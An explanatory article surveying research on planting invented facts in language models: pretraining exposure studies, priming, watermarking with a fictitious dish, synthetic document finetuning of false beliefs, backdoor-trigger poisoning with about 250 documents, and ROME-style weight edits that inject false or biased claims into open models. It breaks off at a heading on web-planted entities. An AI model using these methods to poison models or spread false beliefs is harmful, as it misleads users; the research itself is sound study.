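The best-known case of the public corrupting a chatbot is Microsoft's Tay, which predates all of these systems. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it had posted racist and abusive messages. Some of the worst were sentences that users had asked Tay to repeat, so they are not evidence that it learned from users. Tay also produced offensive replies that nobody had dictated. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, but never published enough technical detail to show whether users had changed the underlying model.

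## Training on documents about invented things

Researchers who train a model themselves can avoid the uncertainty that still surrounds Tay. They choose which documents about an invented entity go into the training data, then question the model without those documents in its context. If the model does better on the seeded facts than on comparable unseeded ones, the training has changed its weights. The experiments must then establish how much text this takes, how long the change lasts, and whether the model has learned the fact itself or something less exact.

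### Ten exposures during pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars under Prime Minister Zorgon. They took versions of the open model OLMo that its developers had saved partway through pretraining. They then resumed pretraining on the text that came next in OLMo's training data, with the passages mixed in.

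The model trained on 40 of the passages ten times each, with 100 training steps (adjustments of the weights) between exposures. It trained on another 40 ten times each, with a different wording each time, and on the last 40 only once. Training then continued for 1,500 steps on ordinary text alone.

The researchers tracked the probability that the model gave to the last few words of test sentences. Some sentences came directly from a passage, some were paraphrases, and some combined information from several places in it. After each exposure to the passage, the probability jumped, then started to fall. The jump was largest for sentences taken directly from the passage and smallest for the combined ones. Over ten exposures the gains added up, because each new jump came before the last one had faded completely.

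To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the gain was left t steps after its final peak:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before).

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability, ℓ_before is its value before the first exposure, and ℓ_peak is its value at the peak after the last one. R starts at 1 and reaches 0 when nothing is left of the gain. It fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t:

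change in R ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁).

In the 7-billion-weight model at the middle of the three pretraining stages tested, each tenfold increase in the number of steps removed another 25% of the peak gain on exact sentences from the repeated passages (a = 0.25). For passages in varied wordings, the loss was 21% (a = 0.21). Identical copies gave a bigger gain at first, but the model forgot them faster, and the two groups ended up with about the same gain.

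If the trend over 1,500 steps continues, the gain from identical copies would disappear after about 105 billion tokens of further training, or about 2.8 billion with batches one-sixteenth the size. Most of that difference arises because smaller batches contain less text. The number of steps before the gain disappears would fall only from about 25,000 to 11,000. With the smaller batches, varied wording also lost its advantage.

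Chang and colleagues conclude that a model will never learn a fact, however long training lasts, unless the fact reappears before the gain from the previous exposure has worn off. Larger models gained more from each exposure, but training the same model for longer did not increase the gain. The researchers measured only probabilities and didn't ask OLMo who governed Mars, so it is unclear whether ten exposures would have been enough for it to name Zorgon.

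### Copies, corpus size and timing

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 or 8 billion weights from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. The texts they added included biographies of made-up people such as Dora Sloan, a competitive diver from Phoenix, Arizona. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the people whose biographies never appeared serve as control entities.

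With 16 copies of a biography among 100 billion tokens, the larger model could almost always supply a missing detail if the question included the rest of the biography. Accuracy dropped considerably when the question gave only the person's name. A model can therefore have Dora's university in its weights and still fail when asked where she studied. At high numbers of copies, an 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrased biographies did better from the name alone than one trained on identical copies.

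On nearly every task, the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. The finished model did not retain the added texts when they appeared only in the first quarter of training, but when they appeared only in the last quarter, it retained more than a model trained on them throughout. These runs used the smaller model, but they show forgetting over a full pretraining run, which Chang and colleagues had to extrapolate.

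### Learning the style, or only a word

A better score after training doesn't prove that the model learned the seeded facts. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to invent events and write about each one in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They wrote questions about the events and kept only those that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the documents. They trained several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text.

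Accuracy on four-option questions rose, and it rose more in larger models. Training on the web text alone did not produce this improvement. But in one version of the experiment, the researchers trained on only two-thirds of the events, and accuracy on questions about the remaining third rose almost as much as on questions about the events in the training data.

The models may have learned what sort of answer tends to be right in such stories. The stories may also have overlapped, because a language model asked for many inventions tends to repeat itself, as it does with the name Elena Vasquez. Kirchenbauer and colleagues say they can't separate the two kinds of learning. If they had tested the models only on the events used in training, the whole gain would have looked like knowledge of those events.

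They also trained models on bare outlines that listed each event's people, places and details. The models memorised the outlines quickly but improved least on the questions. This fits the benefit of paraphrasing in Hubble, though there were so few outlines that training also repeated them many more times than the stories.

Another problem is that a seeded detail can turn up in answers about other things. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind prepared 1,320 short texts, many of them strange, and trained a model on one at a time, including it as one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. After training on a text stating that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, the model described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", and also described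 sand and human skin as vermilion.

Training a model on a text can raise the probability of the text's key word in response to unrelated prompts on the same theme. The researchers call this priming and measure it by dividing the word's probability after training by its probability before, averaged over those prompts. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the word in its original text before training. Priming was common when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000 and slight when it was higher. This pattern was already visible after three exposures to the text, spaced 20 batches apart. It was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the model's context instead of training on it.

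This creates a difficulty for anyone choosing seeded facts. "Dances in the rain" is a good one because a model is unlikely to guess it, but the same improbability makes it more likely to spill over onto other animals. If a trained model reports that wags dance in the rain, the tester should ask about an unseeded animal as well. (One-eighth of every batch is a far heavier dose than a web page would get in pretraining, so spill-over from public text may be much weaker.)

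Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming. Rewriting a text so that it led up to the surprising word more gradually cut the median priming score by 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and by about half in Gemma and Llama. Discarding the largest 8% of the changes to the weights cut the score by 96% in PaLM 2, and the model still remembered the text.

### Heritage Pie

Publishers could use invented entities to find out whether a company has trained on their text, much as the dictionary editors used "esquivalience". Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* with an invented dish called Heritage Pie. The researchers first take a type of thing, such as food, clothing or buildings, from a database of word meanings. A language model proposes a name and about 50 real options for each attribute, and the researchers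 pick one at random for each. Heritage Pie came from Argentina and contained pheasant, okra and papaya. Another model then wrote the documents about it.

The name alone would be a poor choice, because it is two ordinary words and some bakery may well sell a heritage pie. But the random attributes come from four lists of 50 options, which allow 6.25 million combinations, so a real pie is very unlikely to match them all.

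To test a model, Cui and colleagues compare its loss on the seeded statement with its loss on 1,000 control statements. Loss is lower when the model finds a text more probable. The controls keep the pie's name but draw other attributes from the same lists, as in "Heritage Pie is from France." The result is a z-score:

z = (loss on the seeded statement − mean loss on the controls) / standard deviation of the controls.

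If the controls had a mean loss of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the seeded statement had a loss of 2.6, z would be −2. The researchers count any z below −1.7 as significant. Since the seeded attributes came from the same lists as the controls, a model not trained on the documents would score below that threshold about one time in 20.

In a small model with 160 million weights, trained from scratch on 100 million tokens, the watermark passed at every document length once there were at least 256 documents, which made up less than 0.1% of the training text. The signal weakened as the researchers increased the training text towards a billion tokens. Word-for-word repetition gave a somewhat stronger signal than varied documents, but the difference shrank as the number of documents grew. In Hubble, variety helped with questions that gave only a name. The two results are compatible,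 because memorised wording helps more on a test that scores a fixed sentence than on an open question.

Varying the documents helped them get through data cleaning. The pie documents passed two standard filters, one that removes long passages found in more than one document and another that removes near-identical documents. A third filter, which the researchers designed to detect suspicious repetition, did not flag them because they resembled ordinary text too closely. But the researchers ran these tests with 25 documents, about a tenth of the number the small model needed, and overlap would be more likely in a larger set. They did not test filters that judge quality or check facts.

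The most convincing result came from a larger model, the finished OLMo-7B, which had already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. Cui and colleagues trained it on another 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie. The z-score was −5.4. After further training on ordinary trivia questions, it was still −4.6, and the model gave the right attribute in 76.5% of its answers to open questions about the pie.

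The experiment has no control for whether the model links pheasant to Heritage Pie in particular. All 1,000 control statements concern that pie, so they show only that the model favors pheasant over turkey in it. Given the priming that Sun and colleagues found, a model trained on a thousand recipes containing "pheasant" might associate pheasant with any unfamiliar pie. Asking about a second invented pie would show whether it does. The trivia training was also brief compared with what a company does before releasing a chatbot.

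### Synthetic document finetuning

The pie's documents were a small addition to ordinary text. Synthetic document finetuning uses far more text about a single claim. Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in April 2025, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, built on it. Their version has five steps:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences.
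2. Have a language model list kinds of document that such a world would contain, such as textbooks and news articles, and then ideas for each kind.
3. Generate the full documents, then have the model criticise and revise them.
4. Put a short marker at the start of each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these measures, the model brings up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
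5. Train a finished chatbot model to predict this text, as in pretraining.

The researchers used 40,000 documents for each claim, plus 40,000 web pages. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used the same number of documents, each about 500 tokens long, so a model is trained on about 20 million tokens about one claim. Using fewer documents or adding more unrelated text reduced the bias towards the claim in the model's internal activity, but also affected how strongly the model believed the claim.

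Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims of varying plausibility, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model used that temperature in recipes and in code for a smart oven. For most claims it also held its position when told that it had just learned something false, and through four rounds of argument with Claude. In a separate test on another model, extra reasoning before answering made almost no difference.

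Training implanted absurd claims less firmly. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The closest comparison to an invented entity is a claim about an event after the model's training cutoff, because nothing in the training data contradicts it. The researchers tried to train a classifier to distinguish planted claims from true ones using a smaller model's internal activity, but it failed on every claim of this type. However, the untrained model already treated many of these claims as plausible, and an invented name would have left less room for guessing. The model also declined to answer half the questions about these claims before training, compared with 20% after, and the scores exclude those refusals.

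### A fact in a tag

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false facts, put each document's fact in the tag at its start, and trained Qwen3-8B on the results. They then filled the tag with a fact that appeared in none of the training documents and questioned the model in an ordinary chat.

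On simple questions about the new facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. These rates seem to include answers that openly cite the tag. Without those answers, the rates were about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. The researchers used 100 documents for each fact, so the 10,000-fact model was also trained on 100 times as much text as the 100-fact model. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise came from the variety of facts.

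The training changed the model's weights so that it treated whatever the tag contained as true, but the weights never stored the new fact. The model read the fact from its context, so it should stop making the claim when the tag is empty. In one example, the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model wrote in its reasoning, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates". A chatbot may say it remembers something it read seconds earlier, so its own account of where a fact came from isn't evidence that it learned the fact in training.

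The trained model also asserted the claim less often when challenged. The researchers told the model twice in a row that reliable sources contradicted the claim. The original model still asserted it at the end of 0.6% of these conversations, and the trained model at the end of 47%. The trained model's rate rose to 55% after further training that rewarded answers for using the fact without mentioning the tag. That reward makes the later figures harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to hide its source without believing the fact any more firmly. Models trained on a single fact kept asserting it more often when challenged.

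Two of the weaker results matter most for invented entities. The method did worse with events after the training cutoff, which the model knew nothing about and tended to attribute to the prompt. It would probably do the same with a claim about wags. A larger model, with 27 billion weights, acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt, so it was mostly just following the tag.

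Both kinds of training had a side effect on the real-or-fictional score, which measures how strongly a model favours "real" over "fictional" for a given name. These are the means for Qwen3-8B on the set of invented names and their real matches:

| Training | Real things | Invented things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Documents about one false fact (mean of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
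| Many facts, each in a tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The models became more likely to accept invented things as real, including names such as orrenite that the researchers use only for testing. They didn't start to doubt real things, and their answers about famous fiction such as Hogwarts barely changed. So a model that calls the wag real after training on documents about wags may now say the same of any unfamiliar animal. It has learned about wags only to the extent that it accepts the wag more readily than a control entity.

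### Planted triggers and planted facts

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a trigger in a model, and that number stayed about the same as the training text grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In Hubble and the Heritage Pie experiment, however, a fixed number of documents had less effect when the training text contained more ordinary text.

Model size may be part of the explanation. Souly and colleagues trained their larger models on more text, which diluted the bad examples, but Wei and colleagues found that larger models retain a text from fewer copies, so faster learning could have offset the dilution. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the number of bad examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues finetuned a model of fixed size.

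The model also has to learn something different. Souly and colleagues' models only had to produce gibberish of any kind after a phrase that the test repeated exactly. To pass a test about wags, a model has to answer "apples" to a question whose wording it may never have seen. The Hubble biographies show how much the prompt matters, since the model did far better when given a whole biography than when given only a name.

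The figure of 250 is therefore evidence that a few hundred documents can affect a large model, but it isn't an estimate of how many are needed to teach one a fact. A fair comparison would train the same model twice on the same ordinary text, once with 250 documents containing a trigger and once with 250 about an invented animal.

### How much the public would have to write

The two views of dilution imply very different numbers of documents for a commercial model. Wei and colleagues put the training text of Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times as much as the small Heritage Pie model was trained on. At that scale, 256 documents might still be enough if only their number matters, but it would take about 38 million if their share of the text matters. The true figure probably lies in between, since larger models learn from fewer exposures, but nobody has narrowed the range for facts.

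A model may also forget what it learned from one document before it reaches the next. If 256 documents were spread evenly through 15 trillion tokens, they would be about 59 billion tokens apart. On the line that Chang and colleagues fitted to identical passages, only about 6% of the gain from one document would be left when the next one arrived. With ten documents, each gain would be gone long before the next document. This extrapolates well beyond the data, which came from one older model, but it suggests that a handful of pages about wags in the pretraining data would have no lasting effect on the model.

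A model is more likely to learn an invented fact late in training. OLMo-7B learned about Heritage Pie from 1,000 documents in a final round of only 100 million tokens, after trillions of tokens that never mentioned it. A page about wags could therefore have much more effect in a small, late training update than in pretraining. But members of the public can't choose when a company uses their text, and usually can't find out.

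The pages also have to remain in the training data after cleaning, which includes removing duplicates. Pages that differ in wording are more likely to remain, and a model trained on them can recall the fact when asked a plain question, but someone has to write them. The pages also have to describe the animal as real, which published discussions of the wag experiment don't.

None of these experiments tested the whole process by which a public page could affect a model's weights. Wei and colleagues added the biographies after the web text had gone through its quality filter, and Chang and colleagues put their passages directly into the training batches. In synthetic document finetuning, the researchers choose all the text.

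## Editing one fact in the weights compared with training

Somebody with a copy of a model's weights can try to find where the model looks up a fact and change the numbers there, instead of writing thousands of documents about wags and training on them. The best-known method for such knowledge edits is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, mainly as a tool for studying how models store facts.

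### Where a model looks up a fact

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention copies information between tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP works on each token separately. To find out which parts supply a fact, Meng and colleagues ran a model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model worked normally and predicted "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the model's original activity at one token in one layer, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

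They did this with 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. The MLPs' share of this effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject as the model reads the end of that subject's name.

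### Moving the Eiffel Tower

ROME changes one matrix, which is a grid of weights, in one of those MLPs. It treats the matrix as a store that maps keys to values. The key is a list of numbers that represents a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower. The value is a list of numbers that carries what the model knows about the subject, including that it is in Paris. Multiplying the matrix by a key gives the value for that key. To move the tower to Rome, ROME replaces the value and leaves the key alone:

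W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- W is the matrix before the edit, and W′ is the matrix after it.
- k is the key for "Eiffel Tower", which the researchers read off inside the MLP at the name's last token. They average it over 50 short random texts that end in the name, so that it doesn't depend on any one context.
- v is the new value. A search finds it by adjusting the MLP's output until the model gives "Rome" a high probability after a prompt about the tower's location. The search also tries to keep the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" the same, so that the tower remains a tower.
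- C summarises which keys the layer usually receives. It equals KKᵀ, where K is a collection of keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- Λ is the gap between the new value and the current one, scaled to the right size.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

Multiplying the new matrix by the tower's key shows that the edit works. The bottom half of Λ cancels, which leaves W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. For any other subject, with key q, the same algebra gives

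W′q = Wq + s(v − Wk), where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk.

So s measures how much the edit affects the other subject. It is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for a subject whose key doesn't overlap with the tower's in this sense. If s were 0.2 for the Louvre, the Louvre's value would shift a fifth as far as the tower's, in the same direction. ROME uses the update that changes the sampled keys' values least overall, but it can't make every s equal to zero.

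In a demonstration on Meng and colleagues' project page, the edited model applied the new location to questions that didn't repeat the original sentence. It treated Rome as the destination when asked about travelling to the tower from Berlin, and it suggested places in Rome when asked what was nearby.

### How researchers score an edit

Most studies use three measures, though the names vary. Success is whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase score measures whether it also gives that answer when the prompt is reworded. The neighbour score measures whether its answers stay the same for subjects the edit should not affect, such as other landmarks in Paris.

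To measure all three, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". These are some of their results for single edits to GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Unaffected neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary finetuning of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Finetuning with a limit on each change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
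| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary finetuning taught the model the new fact but also spread it to most of the neighbours. With the limit, the fact spread to fewer neighbours, but the model often missed rewordings of it. ROME did well on both neighbours and rewordings.

These scores come from a kind of forced choice, because the model passes if it gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would write neither. For ROME, this didn't matter much on the original prompts, where the new answer was on average 97.9 percentage points more likely than the old one. On the reworded prompts, the average difference was 62.7 points.

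### Implications that don't follow

The demonstration works only when the prompt contains the tower's name. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes informal tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J. When a prompt was about Rome's sights but didn't name the tower, the edited model produced text about the Colosseum, as it would have before the edit. When a prompt was about Paris, the output still placed the tower there.

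The key-value design explains this, because ROME writes the new value under the key for "Eiffel Tower", and a prompt that never mentions the tower doesn't produce that key. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in one direction, so the reverse of a statement needs a separate edit. Similarly, after an edit changed Jeff Bezos's native language to French, the model used the new fact whenever his name appeared, but not reliably when the prompt called him the founder of Amazon.

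The edits also spread in unintended ways. One edit in the post made the model associate cheese with cow's poop instead of cow's milk. It had no visible effect on what the model wrote about "fromage", the French word for cheese. But "milk" became less probable for every other cheese the author checked, including cheddar and feta, as one would expect if their keys overlap with the key for "cheese". In a project that the post cites, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

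### More edits and newer methods

ROME edits only one fact at a time, and according to the LessWrong post, the model's performance suffers after about ten edits. Its successor MEMIT, from the same group, spreads each change over five or six layers and can make thousands of edits at once.

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, restricts the change Δ to a weight matrix W so that ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ is a collection of keys whose values should stay the same. Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the edited matrix returns the same values as before for those keys. In practice, this protects only knowledge that the sampled keys represent.

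By 2026, editing methods worked at a far larger scale. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite work on a million edits with a method called UltraEdit. But keeping a model stable through a long series of edits was still an open problem in November 2026. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) addresses this problem, and *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) proposes another way to restrain the changes.

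### Realistic questions

Most of the near-perfect scores for editing come from tests that give the model a lot of help. Many use teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes as placing the correct answer after the question and having the model predict each token from the correct ones before it. Suppose an edit should teach a model that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. A model that would have started with the wrong first name can still get credit for "Coppola", because the test has already supplied "Horacio". Many tests also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which leaves out whatever the model would write next.

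Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed this help. They took questions a model had answered wrongly and edited in the right answers one at a time. They then let the model write freely and had another model judge its answers. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Scores varied widely between methods, with ROME at 58.5% and a method called GRACE at 1.2%.

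The early cut-off had hidden many of the errors. When ROME edited Llama-3-8b and the question came without instructions, 95.4% of answers were right if cut off at the length of the correct answer, but only 47.8% were still right when the model finished writing. One edited model, which only had to answer "April 1st", wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated the correct name over and over. These are bad answers for a user, but the stricter score is probably too harsh for a tester who only wants to know whether an edit put a name into the weights, because the model did produce the name.

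When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, ROME's success rate fell to 0.1% on all three models they tested. The models also failed almost every unrelated question, so the edits had damaged far more than the targeted facts. MEMIT did no better when it made the edits one at a time. It worked best when it made them all in a single batch, but no method the researchers tested in batches reached a 30% success rate.

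### When a model writes one answer and picks another

Gu and colleagues tested three newer methods on 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They asked the model to write an answer, then asked it to choose from a list that contained both its old answer and the new one. These are the shares of questions on which it gave the new answer:

| Method | With teacher forcing | Writing freely | Choosing from a list |
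|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

With RLEdit and UltraEdit, the model often wrote the new answer and then picked the old one from the list. For example, when asked which fictional universe Superman belongs to, one edited model wrote "DC Universe" but chose "New Gods". Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance and argue that the edits changed the model's output without replacing what it has stored.

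The opposite happened in the wag experiment with users' ratings, where the model came to favour the seeded fact in forced-choice questions but hardly ever mentioned it in open ones. Neither kind of question is therefore enough on its own to test what a model has learned.

AlphaEdit did well on the list, but the edited model picked the new answer only 5.9% of the time when its context included a passage supporting the old one. Given a passage supporting the new answer, the unedited model picked it 88.5% of the time, more often than the edited model did with no passage. AlphaEdit also lowered the model's scores on standard benchmarks as the number of edits grew.

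Undoing an edit doesn't restore the model either. Gu and colleagues edited in 1,000 answers, replaced them with conflicting ones, and then edited the first answers back in. The model edited with AlphaEdit picked the first answers 79.4% of the time after the first round of edits but only 56.8% after the third.

### Can an edit create an animal?

Almost all of this work changes facts about real things, but ROME's formula doesn't require the subject to exist. A model computes a key for any name it reads, so an editor could store a value under "wag" as well as under "Eiffel Tower".

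It is doubtful that editing would teach the model that a wag is an animal. The search for the new value is designed to preserve the model's existing idea of what the subject is. That helps when editing a fact about the Eiffel Tower, but if a model takes "wag" to mean a joker, the edited model may describe a joker who lives in the jungle. The habitat, the apples and the dancing would also each need a separate edit, and a question such as "Which animal dances in the rain?" would need another.

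Several edits to one subject can interfere with each other. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method called RoSE to address this problem. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RoSE scored 67.3% overall on an instruction-following test after 20 edits in a row and 59.2% after 40. A description of an animal could fit into 20 edits, but about a third of the model's answers might not follow it.

The standard measures would need to change too. CounterFact's success score compares the new answer with the old one, and its neighbours are subjects for which the old answer is true. There is no old answer for what wags eat, so a tester could compare "apples" with other foods instead and use control entities as the neighbours.

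### Common claims and specialist ones

The closest evidence on unfamiliar subjects comes from *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, 2026). The researchers inserted two kinds of false claims into five open models. Some were about everyday subjects, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips. Others used specialist terms, such as the claim that osteoblasts (the cells that build bone) impede myelination (the insulation of nerve fibres).

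On Llama3-8b, ROME succeeded with 90% of the everyday claims and 52% of the specialist ones. The other four models don't show such a clear gap, and on two of them ROME did better with the specialist claims. These are the averages over all five models, with the everyday claims first in each cell:

| Method | Direct question | Rephrased question | Related question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 74% / 65% | 49% / 48% | 50% / 16% |
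| Finetuning of one layer | 60% / 51% | 45% / 37% | 49% / 32% |
| Claim placed in the prompt | 92% / 89% | 77% / 83% | 85% / 53% |

The last column covers related questions, which test whether the claim carries over to something it implies, for example by asking what "immunizations" contain after an edit about vaccines. It shows the most consistent pattern, with every combination of model and method doing worse on specialist claims.

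Difficulty connecting an edited fact to a subject the model barely knows probably explains only part of ROME's drop from 50% to 16%. The score also fell from 85% to 53% when the claim was in the prompt and the model only had to read it. Some of the related questions probably depend on specialist knowledge that the models lacked, whatever the method. ROME's larger relative loss suggests that unfamiliar subjects make edits shallower, though it doesn't show by how much. Osteoblasts also exist and appear in textbooks, so even these claims aren't about invented entities.

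Chen and colleagues found a side effect that the usual neighbour score wouldn't detect. They edited Llama3-8b to accept a single stereotyped statement about gender, and repeated this with five different statements. On average, the share of biased answers to questions about race rose from 29.6% to 51.1%. The questions don't contain enough information to answer them, so "unknown" is the unbiased answer. Since the edit replaced "unknown" with a definite answer in one case, the model may have become less likely to answer "unknown" in general. An edit about wags could have the same effect on questions about other unfamiliar animals.

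### A prompt, an edit and 40,000 documents

The studies so far mostly compare edits with other edits. Slocum and colleagues compared editing with prompting and synthetic document finetuning, using all three methods to try to plant each of their 24 false claims. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one. For editing, they broke a long description of the false claim into single statements and inserted them with AlphaEdit.

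They first tested whether each model would use a claim without being asked about it directly. A model that treats 450°F as the right temperature for baking cakes, for instance, should allow for extra oven wear when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted model and the document-trained model both did this for most claims. The edited model often learned one aspect of a claim but rarely applied it more widely.

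The document-trained model also maintained most claims when challenged. The prompted model often abandoned the claim under the same challenges, and the edited model also did poorly.

When the researchers told a model that had not been trained on the documents to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on ordinary questions about the claim but poorly when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. The document-trained model passed both tests for most claims, so it was probably doing more than pretending.

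Finally, they trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to tell true statements from false ones about unrelated subjects, then applied it to the planted claims. After either prompting or document training, it usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, so by this measure a claim in the prompt looks much like one learned in training.

A stricter classifier separated them better. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained the classifier to recognise the false ones. It detected most of them, whichever planting method was used, and missed only the most plausible claims from document training. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the detected claims, because the classifier may have been responding to the wording of the training documents instead.

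The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which links a short subject to a short object. The researchers wanted to plant whole stories, with details such as the exact margin of a vote on a Kansas abortion amendment. When they shortened a statement too much, the model couldn't connect it to the rest of the story, but when they kept the details, AlphaEdit linked the new fact to the surrounding words as well as to the subject. Inserting more versions of each statement didn't consistently help. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well AlphaEdit changes one simple fact, but they are still relevant to invented entities, because a description of an invented animal is also a story with several parts.

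The document experiments suggest another reason why edits stay shallow. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied how much they differed from one another. When every document paraphrased the same description, the model answered direct questions about the claim as well as it did after varied training, but it used the claim much less in related tasks. A model seems to need to see a fact used in many different ways before it can apply it, and an edit supplies only a few sentences. The amount of text also matters, since models typically began to accept a claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

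In one variation, the researchers trained models on generated conversations instead of documents, which bears on what a company's model might learn from chats. The claims took hold as well as they did with documents when the researchers trained on both sides of each conversation. The effect was weaker when they trained only on the chatbot's side, which is the usual practice. If a company follows that practice, a user's statement that wags like apples would serve only as context for the chatbot's reply.

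### Who can use each method

Because an edit requires access to the weights, its success says very little about what someone can do by typing into ChatGPT or Claude.

Anyone can download an open model's weights, edit them and publish the result. Chen and colleagues warn that a person could spread false claims this way, and that users might not notice. After a single ROME edit with a false claim, Llama3-8b's scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 1.3 percentage points of the original. Inspecting the weights may reveal more than these tests do, because *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME's update leaves a pattern that can identify the edited layer. The false claim reaches only the people who use the edited copy.

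The methods compare as follows:

| | Prompt | Training on ratings | Training on documents | Knowledge edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Anyone who can write to the chatbot | The company, with ratings that users supply | The company, or anyone able to finetune a model | Anyone with a copy of the weights |
| What changes | The context | The weights, through many small adjustments | The weights, through many small adjustments | One or a few matrices, through a calculated change |
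| Who is affected | One conversation, or one account if the app saves a memory | Everyone who uses the updated model | Everyone who uses the updated model | Everyone who uses the edited copy |
| How long it lasts | Until the text leaves the context | Unclear, since later training may weaken it | Through a short round of further training in one test, and otherwise unclear | As long as the copy stays unchanged |
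| What typically breaks | The model drops the claim when challenged | The claim rarely appears in answers to open questions | The claim turns up in unrelated answers, and other invented names start to seem real | Implications don't follow, and many edits in a row can ruin the model |

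## Planting invented things on the web and asking live chatbots

A web page can reach anyone whose chatbot searches the web, while a knowledge edit affects only people who use the edited copy of a model. The page's author also needs no access to a model. Several testers have therefore published invented entities on public websites and then questioned widely used chatbots about them. They couldn't inspect the weights or the training data, so they had to use the answers and their timing to infer how a chatbot had picked up a planted fact.

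### Bixonimania

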